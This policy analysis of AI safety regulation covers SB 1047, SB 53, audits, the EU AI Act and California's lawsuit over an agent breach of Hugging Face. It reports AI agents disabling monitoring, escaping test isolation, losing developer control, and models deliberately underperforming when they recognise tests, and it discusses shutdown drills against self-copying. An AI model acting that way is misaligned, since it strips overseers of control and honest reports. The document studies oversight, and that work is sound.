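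Marks probably work best on content from people who don't want to deceive anyone, such as an advertiser or a student who is allowed to use AI. Someone planning a fraud can remove the mark or choose a model that doesn't add one. Software that looks for other signs of AI can help, but its accuracy varies between text, sound and pictures.

### Why efficacy is hard to show

The worst harms are rare, which makes it hard to test whether safety measures prevent them. Train control prevents so few accidents that researchers would need a year of national data to measure its effect, and a major AI disaster may never have happened. If a test of *n* tasks finds no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the usual upper limit at 95% confidence). For 54,000 tasks with no serious failure, that limit is one in 18,000. At that rate, a company running 10 million similar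 tasks a day would have more than 500 serious failures daily.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by ordering a model to misbehave, as OpenAI did in the sabotage test. They can then measure how often monitors catch sabotage without waiting for it to occur unprompted, but they still don't know how often a model would attempt it unprompted or whether it would do so in the same way.

Models also change within months. A study of seat belts remains useful for decades because human bodies don't change. A study of GPT-5.5 would have suggested that models can hardly control their written reasoning, but that was no longer true two models later. A regulator who waits several years for thorough evidence may get it for a model that is no longer in use. Attackers adapt too, so a filter that blocks every known attack may not block new ones.

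Some models can recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. In experiments, models have deliberately performed worse than they could, and Astra can do this undetected when told to. OpenAI lists test awareness as one limitation of its results on Astra's behavior. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but the most convincing check would be to watch the model in ordinary use. Privacy and the volume of use make that hard to do closely.

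Finally, developers control most of the evidence, as the railroads did with their data on electronic brakes. They know what went wrong in training, and they use more capable models internally than the ones they sell. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders cannot simply repeat the developers' experiments with their own. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as an attempt to produce more evidence by making companies disclose the basis for their safety practices and letting officials check it.

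Since companies use several safeguards at once, even a fall in incidents would not show which one was responsible. A company could find out more by varying one safeguard at a time, at least for the less dangerous kinds of misuse. For example, it could compare two ways of ranking alerts, but switching off protection against biological weapons for half of all users would be irresponsible.

### The evidence for each measure

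| Measure | Does it exist? | Does it work in tests? | Does it reduce harm in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes, at many companies | Partly; they reveal some abilities but predict behavior in use poorly | Unknown, though results have led companies to tighten safeguards |
| Independent audits and embedded evaluators | Occasional audits, with no common standard | One short investigation corrected part of a company's account | Unknown |
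| Filters against misuse | Yes, in wide use | Often, but persistent attackers still succeed | Probably for casual misuse; unknown for determined attackers |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Yes, and OpenAI has expanded it | Very well in one sabotage test when the monitor also saw actions; less well on reasoning alone | Unknown; OpenAI claims it would have given a day's warning in July |
| Isolation of models under test | Yes | It blocks some attempts; OpenAI's August report gives no test results for its new controls | It failed to prevent the July breach |
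| Emergency shutdown | Partly; OpenAI was still building company-wide tools in August | Unknown | It came too late to prevent the July breach |
| Written safety cases | At an early stage | Unknown | Unknown |
| Marks on AI-generated content | Yes | Partly; people can remove or forge them | Unknown, and probably little against deliberate fraud |

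## AI developers' objections and the replies

Many of the objections to required AI safety measures appeared in 2024, in a dispute over California's Senate Bill 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill that February. It covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor. The state could have sued before any harm occurred. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, put the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

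Legislators softened the bill in mid-August, adopting many changes requested by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They dropped a proposed new state agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Some opponents wrote before these changes and some after, so not every objection applied to the final bill. Supporters thought the bill was modest. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

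Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) credits members of Congress with helping to defeat it. Eight California Democrats had written to him about it, according to a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats. Newsom (2024) said that any California rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He complained that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that Newsom was faulting the bill for going both too far and not far enough.

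### Measures that developers called impossible

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, by the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, points out that a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that the bill's shutdown duty applied only to models in the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz thought this exempted modified versions but not the original model. Clearer wording could have settled that. But while exempting published models makes the duty feasible, it also means the duty has no effect on them.

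Andreessen Horowitz warned that hackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. But many businesses already rely on models that run on the developer's computers and that the developer can withdraw at any time. Her objection is stronger for models that people download to avoid that dependence.

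SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, claimed that the bill would force developers to "attempt the impossible" by foreseeing and preventing every misuse of their models. Nobody could do that, but Wiener described a lighter duty to test the largest models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps if a model had it. The largest developers had already promised this to the White House and at a summit in Seoul.

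Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in August that the amended bill was probably a "feasible compliance burden" for companies like itself. The company had already applied its safety policy to two product launches, though the first had exposed many ambiguities in the policy. These launches are good evidence that a large developer can write and follow a safety protocol, but not that the protocol reduces harm.

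### Tests that did not exist yet

In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren argued that AI safety science was "still in its infancy". She said that developers had no standard way to find out whether a model could cause the harms the bill named, and that the bill relied on official guidance nobody had written. SIIA and Andreessen Horowitz made the same complaint. Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had published a detailed draft, and that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never act.

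The objection is stronger against some parts of the bill than others. A court rejected the early airbag rule because carmakers could not predict whether they would pass its test. Developers faced a similar problem in July 2024, when the bill required "reasonable assurance" of safety but defined this only as less than certainty. It is unfair to fine a company for failing a standard that vague. But even without an agreed pass mark, a company can run the best tests available and publish the results.

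Anthropic (2024) warned in July that the state might be wrong about which measures work and might lock the industry into poor practices. A month later, it suggested that detailed rules could make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. Two years without detailed rules had passed by August 2026, but auditors still have no common standard and most measures still lack evidence from real use.

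### Small firms and open models

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect startups, because several it had funded had raised more than that. But a startup can raise $100 million without spending that much to train a single model, and one that can spend that much can probably afford an auditor. If legal and audit costs were, say, $2 million, they would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million model and 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion one. The burden would be proportionally heavier for the smaller firm, but it would not be ruinous.

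The firm had a better point about companies that modify someone else's model. The bill covered a modified version if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever it cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the extra training would cost about $30 million, which few startups would spend. But computing gets cheaper, so the rule would have reached smaller firms over time. Anthropic instead proposed a dollar limit of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

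A dollar limit has the opposite weakness. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* describes how a competitor could train a model six months later, when computing cost less, and escape the rules. Newsom made a similar complaint about smaller models. Andreessen Horowitz compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted supercomputers less powerful than today's phones. The comparison shows that a computing threshold needs regular revision, which the bill allowed from 2027.

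The concern about open models was harder to answer. Many small companies build on models that large ones publish, and outsiders can examine those models for flaws. Lofgren expected large developers to stop publishing models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. She cited a federal study that recommended watching for risks from open models but not restricting them yet. Wiener's answer about shutdown did not address liability. Any rule strict enough to make a developer hesitate before publishing a dangerous model will probably also make it hesitate before publishing some harmless ones.

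### Guarantees about what other people do

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the bill required "unrealistic guarantees". It asked Newsom to imagine making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever use the engine to build a dangerous car. NetChoice (2024), another trade association, objected in a joint letter that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them.

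Anthropic replied in its July letter, although it then opposed the bill. It agreed that a laptop maker should not be liable when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, since the maker cannot realistically prevent this. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

The engine comparison also overstates what the final bill required. By then the standard was "reasonable care", which in ordinary negligence law means taking sensible precautions, not removing every risk. The Chamber still doubted that a developer who could not rule out disaster could ever reasonably release a model. Its best example was a third party who trains a published model on weapons data that the original developer left out. The developer can do little about that after publication, so the question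 is whether it should have published the model.

### How much evidence to demand

Newsom's demand for empirical evidence was part of a wider dispute. In 2024 seventeen researchers argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until researchers understood how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and argue that demanding evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to get.

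"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they work. A ban on a food ingredient is an example of substantive regulation, and a required nutrition label is an example of process regulation. The paper accepts that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argues that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce information. Its 15 suggestions include registering large models, reporting incidents, requiring independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By its count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI institute.

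Casper and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the evidence will emerge by itself. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers also advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a plaintiff might use the document in court. Some harms to society are hard to study in a laboratory, so a government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect them.

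This is a good case for reporting rules, though Casper and colleagues understate their drawbacks. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the useful information hard to find. Independent assessments also take expert time and computing power, although a company of OpenAI's size can easily afford them. More importantly, incident reports show what went wrong, but seldom whether a particular safeguard would have prevented it. Finding that out takes the kind of comparison that the train-control law failed to require.

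Casper and colleagues also criticize the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its authors had industry ties. Its authors later added a general note that some of them had unlisted affiliations. The ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of the question. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts simulations, deliberate attacks on models and lessons from history as evidence, as well as harm that has already occurred. It recommends that companies publish information about their safety practices and that the state protect whistleblowers. It also recommends a system for reporting harmful events and legal protection for outside evaluators. It takes no position on any particular bill.

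Rishi Bommasani was the first author of the 2024 article and a lead writer of the California report, so the two camps are closer than their slogans make them sound. Both support gathering more evidence, and they disagree mostly about how much a government should require before it has that evidence.

### Tobacco, the ozone layer and other comparisons

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three similar-sounding quotations without attribution and invite readers to guess which are about AI. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

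Tobacco is a poor match for the 2024 dispute over the AI bill SB 1047. By 1965 many people had died of lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused it. The tobacco industry was denying harm that researchers had measured, while SB 1047 concerned disasters that had not happened. It was also clear that people who smoked less would be safer. With AI, it is uncertain how large the danger is and how well the remedies would work.

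The ozone layer is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it. But they knew from their theory what to measure, and forecasts of AI disasters are rarely that specific. Casper and colleagues also mention the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights. They are right that a good record can create false confidence, but they note that people had neglected safety warnings, so the problem was partly a failure to use the available evidence.

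All these comparisons are with cases where the people who wanted to act proved right. When railroads asked for better evidence about electronic brakes, an independent panel agreed that the evidence was inconclusive. Two industries can use the same words without both being wrong. The tobacco comparison works better as a warning about who controls the research, since AI companies hold most of the data and employ or fund many of the people who study it.

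### Liability instead of prescribed measures

A government could avoid choosing unproven measures by making developers pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that this kind of liability has an advantage over safety rules when firms understand their risks better than the regulator does. It also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm occurs. Rules have an advantage when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause or could escape being sued. Shavell thought using both was often best.

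AI developers know much more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to rely on liability. But a disaster could cost more than any company is worth. A developer that cannot pay for all the harm has too little reason to buy safeguards, just as the SAFETY Act's cap on claims can discourage care. Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used.

Anthropic proposed a form of liability in its July 2024 letter. Developers of the most expensive models would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not decide its contents. Officials could act before any harm only if a company had no protocol, failed to follow its protocol or lied about it, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. After an event with mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken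 reasonable care.

Anthropic thought the proposal would satisfy people who doubted the risk, since they could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril", but most of the peril would fall on other people. The proposal also postpones the problem of missing science. If nobody can say before a disaster which protocols are good enough, a court will have to decide afterwards, when omissions look obvious, and it could punish a careful company that was unlucky.

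### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that harms a whole community. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A judge may therefore have to weigh harms against benefits much as a safety regulator would. No court had ruled on the claims when the case was reported.

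California's lawsuit against OpenAI isn't the kind of case Anthropic had in mind in 2024. The damage was probably far below $500 million. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, and that Hugging Face found no effect on other models or data that its customers use. But the claim about misleading statements resembles the honesty rules Anthropic wanted.

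California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI companies would owe $400,000 in total, too little to deter companies of that size. The court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The most important demand may be for a court order, which Engadget expects to force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments (*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). The liability case would then end in prescribed safety measures, chosen by a judge for one company.

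According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If that is right, the investigation revealed more than voluntary disclosure had, though a subpoena takes longer to produce information than a duty to report would. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

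Bonta also relies on what OpenAI chose to publish. He cites the company's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. A law requiring all of them to report the same things would remove that option.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had worked extensively to understand the problem and had published independent reports as well as its own. The objection is a reasonable argument for a rule that applies to the whole industry, but it does not show that OpenAI took enough care.

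### Who sets the standard, and who checks

By late 2026 several developers were asking for binding rules, and Anthropic had drafted its own bill. Much of the argument is now about what the rules should contain and who should enforce them. On 18 November Governor Newsom released a report by four experts, and a few days later he said he had drafted a bill. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reports that Newsom wants legislators to pass it before he leaves office.

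The proposals, as described by CalMatters and in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), are in some ways stricter than the 2024 bill that Anthropic had tried to narrow:

| | SB 1047 in July 2024 | Anthropic's request in July 2024 | California's proposals in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Developers, taking account of state guidance | Developers | The state |
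| Deadline to report serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | Yes |
| State power to act before harm | Broad | Missing or broken protocols, lies and imminent catastrophe | Includes emergency shutdown orders |

State law now allows 15 days for reports, as Anthropic had requested. Anthropic had argued that a deadline as short as 72 hours would distract people dealing with the incident. That is a fair objection to requiring a full report within 48 hours, but a short notice with details to follow would largely address it.

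The experts also want the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies, so that developers do not choose who checks them. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the groups that investigated the July breach, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Assigned auditors would feel less of this pressure, though a developer may reasonably worry about whether auditors it did not choose are competent and will keep its secrets.

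Tino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 California study before becoming Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by the report's attention to independent evaluation. In the remarks CalMatters quotes, he did not endorse the shutdown power or the proposed limits on using AI to design more powerful AI. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports warmer reactions from safety groups, but its source is the governor's office. One of those groups, AVERI, is a nonprofit that works on independent AI audits, so it has an interest in making them compulsory.

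Some of the 2024 objections also apply to the new proposals. Limiting the use of AI to design AI requires a way to measure that use. The report would have developers disclose how much computing power they devote to it, but computing power was a disputed measure of danger in SB 1047. The shutdown power is narrower than critics of a "kill switch" feared, since the state could use it only if a developer could not or would not contain a dangerous system. But officials would have to learn of the danger in time, and in July OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents too late for a state order or a 48-hour deadline to have stopped it.

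Since the veto, the July breach and similar incidents have made it much harder to call loss of control hypothetical, as opponents did in 2024. The incidents provide far less evidence that licensed auditors or shutdown orders would prevent loss of control.

### State or federal law

In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce urged the state to leave AI safety to the federal government, which was already acting under an order from President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Anthropic (2025) also prefers a federal law to a patchwork of state rules, but it endorsed California's SB 53 because it expected AI to keep advancing before the federal government acted. Governor Newsom now offers his plan as a template for national rules, according to the L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

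Andreessen Horowitz also argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because it would burden interstate trade far more than it helped Californians. It cited a 2023 Supreme Court case in which the justices upheld a California law on pork, although most accepted that such a burden can make a state law unconstitutional. The firm's practical objection is stronger, since a developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily follow fifty different sets of rules.

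A federal law could set a minimum that states may exceed, or it could replace state rules with a single standard. Only a single standard would give developers uniform rules, but the public would lose protection if Congress set it lower than California's. A company's support for federal regulation is therefore hard to assess unless the company says whether stricter state laws would survive.

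## Guarantees, cost-sharing and phasing in AI law

Lawmakers have used all three older methods of sharing risk in their rules for AI, but not equally. Phasing is the most common, usually as a later start date. The guarantees are weak, and most of the planned cost-sharing would help auditors and researchers rather than the large developers, who can afford most of what the law now requires. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the same duties keep appearing, such as writing and publishing a safety framework and assessing a model's risks. These duties cost little compared with training a leading model.

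### What California requires now

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that it covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. These frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Each violation can cost them up to $1 million.

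The law lets developers choose their own safeguards. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes the July version of the bill, notes that the bill set no particular standard and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. An unproven safeguard can therefore satisfy the law if the developer describes it honestly and uses it as promised.

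SB 53 should still produce evidence about which safeguards work, but much of it will stay with officials. The California Legislature exempted incident reports, assessments of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law. There are good reasons for this, since an attacker could use a detailed incident report to repeat the incident. But the exemptions will make it hard for outside researchers to compare developers' safeguards.

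### An audit duty that never started

In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee amended SB 53 to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2030. The committee set the late start to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill became law. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reported that the bill had changed since its last hearing "to address opposition concerns".

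Business groups raised a reasonable objection about feasibility. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations call the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". The groups complained that auditors had no standard procedures, no professional rules and too few resources for such complex work.

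But a distant date does little to create an auditing industry. An auditor deciding in 2025 whether to hire staff would have had no guaranteed customers for more than four years, and would have had to guess whether the duty would survive that long. The draft required no trial audits in the meantime. One compulsory trial for each large developer in, say, 2027 would have given auditors some business and shown what they could find.

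Auditors would have checked only whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol, so a developer could have passed by faithfully using a safeguard that didn't work.

California has since begun to regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state designate the more expert ones as independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, after 1 January 2029 nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have financial ties that would compromise their judgment, and they must keep their reports for ten years.

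A California executive order in September brought some of the dates forward. Officials must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, and set up the register and start registering auditors by 1 December 2027. Approving auditors before requiring audits makes sense, because otherwise developers would have to hire people whose competence nobody had checked. It is less clear whether anyone will find out if the audits work, because the July 2026 version of SB 813 allowed, but did not require, pilot programs to test the state's new auditing standards.

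### Audits in Illinois and a later start in New York

Illinois went further than California. In May 2026 its legislature passed SB 315, which requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and by July Governor JB Pritzker had signaled that he would sign it. The auditor gets access to whatever the work requires, and must report on any serious departure from the law, the quality of the company's internal controls and any conflicts of interest. The state can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

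SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These are well established for company accounts, but auditors have not yet agreed on them for AI. Like the audit that California dropped, this one checks whether a developer has complied with the law and its own framework. It may reveal that monitors were switched off for a month, but it does not have to measure how much sabotage they catch when they are on.

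New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a little over a year after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. WXXI News reports that developers have to register from November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes both the New York and the Illinois frameworks as inspired by SB 53. New York's delay gives developers time to write documents and train staff, but does not oblige them to use that time to test their safeguards.

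### Europe's wait for technical standards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Those duties were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported, the EU delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

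The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The act describes its requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into detailed specifications. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. Without a standard, the company has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and the regulator may disagree. American carmakers had a similar complaint in 1972, when a court found the test for airbags too vague.

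Under the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, the duties would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than the dates the EU eventually adopted. The final law has only the fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but the standards could be late again. Tying the start to the standards would have had a different weakness, because companies help write them and some might have worked slowly to delay the duties.

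Neither version required anyone to test a safeguard during the delay. Once the duties apply, a company will have to test a high-risk system before selling it, against performance measures it has chosen in advance. The postponement therefore also delays the evidence from those tests.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply. The testing requirement applies throughout a model's life, but the results do not decide whether a safeguard becomes compulsory.

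### Protection in court and from fines

SB 813 offers developers a small legal benefit for hiring an auditor. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that the developer had an audit under the law "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a point in the developer's favor.

The first version of the bill, in 2025, would have given developers of certified models an affirmative defense against claims for injury or property damage. The certificate could have defeated a claim even if the victim proved that the model caused the harm. By July 2026 the bill no longer included this defense, and only protected companies from being held liable solely because they had not met the state's voluntary standards.

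The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for an audit. Suppose the developer estimates a 2% chance of facing a $100 million claim and a 60% chance of losing if that happens, for an expected loss of $1.2 million. A $1 million audit is worth buying if it provides a complete defense to the claim. If the audit is only evidence and lowers the chance of losing from 60% to 45%, it reduces the expected loss by $300,000, much less than the audit's price.

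The clause could even deter some audits. Under AB 1405, an audit report must describe the faults the auditor found and state whether the developer followed its own safety standards. If the developer then fails to fix those faults, the report gives its opponents in a lawsuit good evidence against it.

A weak guarantee is still easier to defend than a strong one while nobody knows how well the audits work. With an affirmative defense, victims would bear the loss whenever a certified model turned out to be dangerous, much as they do above the SAFETY Act's cap. The developer would also have less reason to look for dangers the auditor had missed. California's clause preserves developers' incentives to look for those dangers, but it will probably attract only developers that already wanted an audit.

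The EU offers clearer protection to companies that enter a regulatory sandbox, where they develop or test an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. If a company keeps to the agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act, though it must still compensate anyone it harms.

This resembles the Coast Guard's program for experimental ballast-water systems, since the company is protected from penalties and the regulator can watch the trial. The EU's version also preserves victims' right to compensation. The regulator must write a report on what it learned but can publish it only if the company agrees. Companies with bad results are the least likely to agree, so the published reports may make the safeguards look better than they are.

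The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet their legal duties, while other developers have to show this another way and can expect more questions. The Commission said that, during the first year, it would assume a signatory was acting in good faith even if it had not yet done everything it promised.

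That leniency ended in August 2026. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, and must take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If signing the code reduced that fine by a fifth, signing would be worth up to €120 million, depending on how likely the company thought a fine was.

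None of these protections covers a developer against a change in the rules, whereas the government promised American landowners that it would not ask for more later. Nine days after Newsom signed California's voluntary audit system into law, he issued an order asking officials to consider making audits compulsory.

### Who pays whom

Public money in the older cases mostly went to the firm that had to install something, whereas much of the argument in AI is about how to pay the people who check the firm. Developers now hire and pay their own evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, sees this as a possible conflict of interest. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for standards for independent evaluation.

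Anthropic has suggested that the government could pay evaluators, or arrange for several developers to pay into a common fund. An evaluator could then criticize one developer without losing its income. A common fund would still depend on the industry as a whole, so the companies should not control its spending.

SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public cloud computing service for AI research and safety testing that is so far only a plan. The July 2025 draft assigned its design to 14 unpaid experts and representatives of universities, unions and the public, and allowed the service to operate only if the legislature funded it. California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the design. The large developers have their own computers, so CalCompute would mainly help outsiders who want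 to study AI but cannot afford to.

In November 2026 a state report suggested funding CalCompute with a surcharge on AI companies' audit fees, according to CalMatters. If ten developers each spent $2 million a year on audits, a 5% surcharge would raise $1 million a year. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing, so the surcharge would pay for the computing for about two and a half such investigations a year, with nothing left for other research.

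A higher surcharge would raise more money but make audits more expensive. If audits are voluntary, some companies will buy fewer of them, and if they are compulsory, companies have a reason to choose the cheapest auditor the state will accept. A charge on a company's revenue, or on the computing power it uses for training, would not discourage thorough audits.

California has also tried to reduce the cost of complying. Under SB 813, officials must avoid making companies repeat work, and should accept an earlier audit that met substantially similar requirements. Someone still has to check what the earlier audit left out. If two audits would cost $2 million each and 70% of the work overlaps, reusing the first cuts the total from $4 million to $2.6 million.

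This also gives early adopters some protection against changing rules, because an audit done this year may still count when a new requirement arrives. Shipowners who had installed foreign-approved ballast systems would have benefited from similar protection in the United States. But the older audit may have covered something other than what the new rule requires. ISO 42001, one of the standards Mondaq mentions, concerns how an organization manages AI. A good result shows that a company has sensible procedures, but not that its agents cannot escape from a test environment.

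| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 | Who pays | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | Planned; needs funding | Taxpayers, and perhaps donors | Researchers and smaller organizations |
| Surcharge on audit fees | Proposed in California | Audited developers | CalCompute's users |
| Public or pooled money for evaluators | Proposed by Anthropic | Taxpayers or developers as a group | Evaluators |
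| Reuse of earlier audits | Law in California | Nobody | Audited companies |

None of these arrangements would pay a large developer to install a safeguard. That seems reasonable for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and it avoids paying them for work they would have done anyway.

### California's emergency shutdown

California's work on an emergency shutdown shows how a government can approach an unproven measure. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required one. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 asked developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. After the breach at Hugging Face, Governor Newsom ordered officials on 18 September 2026 to report on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of several possible requirements. One was a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an independent verification organization (IVO) would check regularly.

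Those were the right questions, which governments often fail to ask. But officials had only 59 days to answer them, enough time to consult experts but not to run a serious trial. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with help from its emergency services office and four outside experts. The report is dated 16 November and runs 85 pages, according to the L.A. Times.

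*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, explains that developers would have to plan with their cloud computing providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access to a model. Outside experts would test the plans regularly and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

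Large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. This is a better requirement than most of the phased ones because a company has to show a result. A drill can show whether staff know what to do, whether the cloud provider responds, and how many copies are still running an hour later. It is less informative about a model that is trying to avoid being stopped, because the model might recognize the drill. Unannounced drills would test the staff better, but the model might still recognize them.

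Under a California proposal, state officials could order the shutdown of an AI model only if its developer failed to contain it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed.

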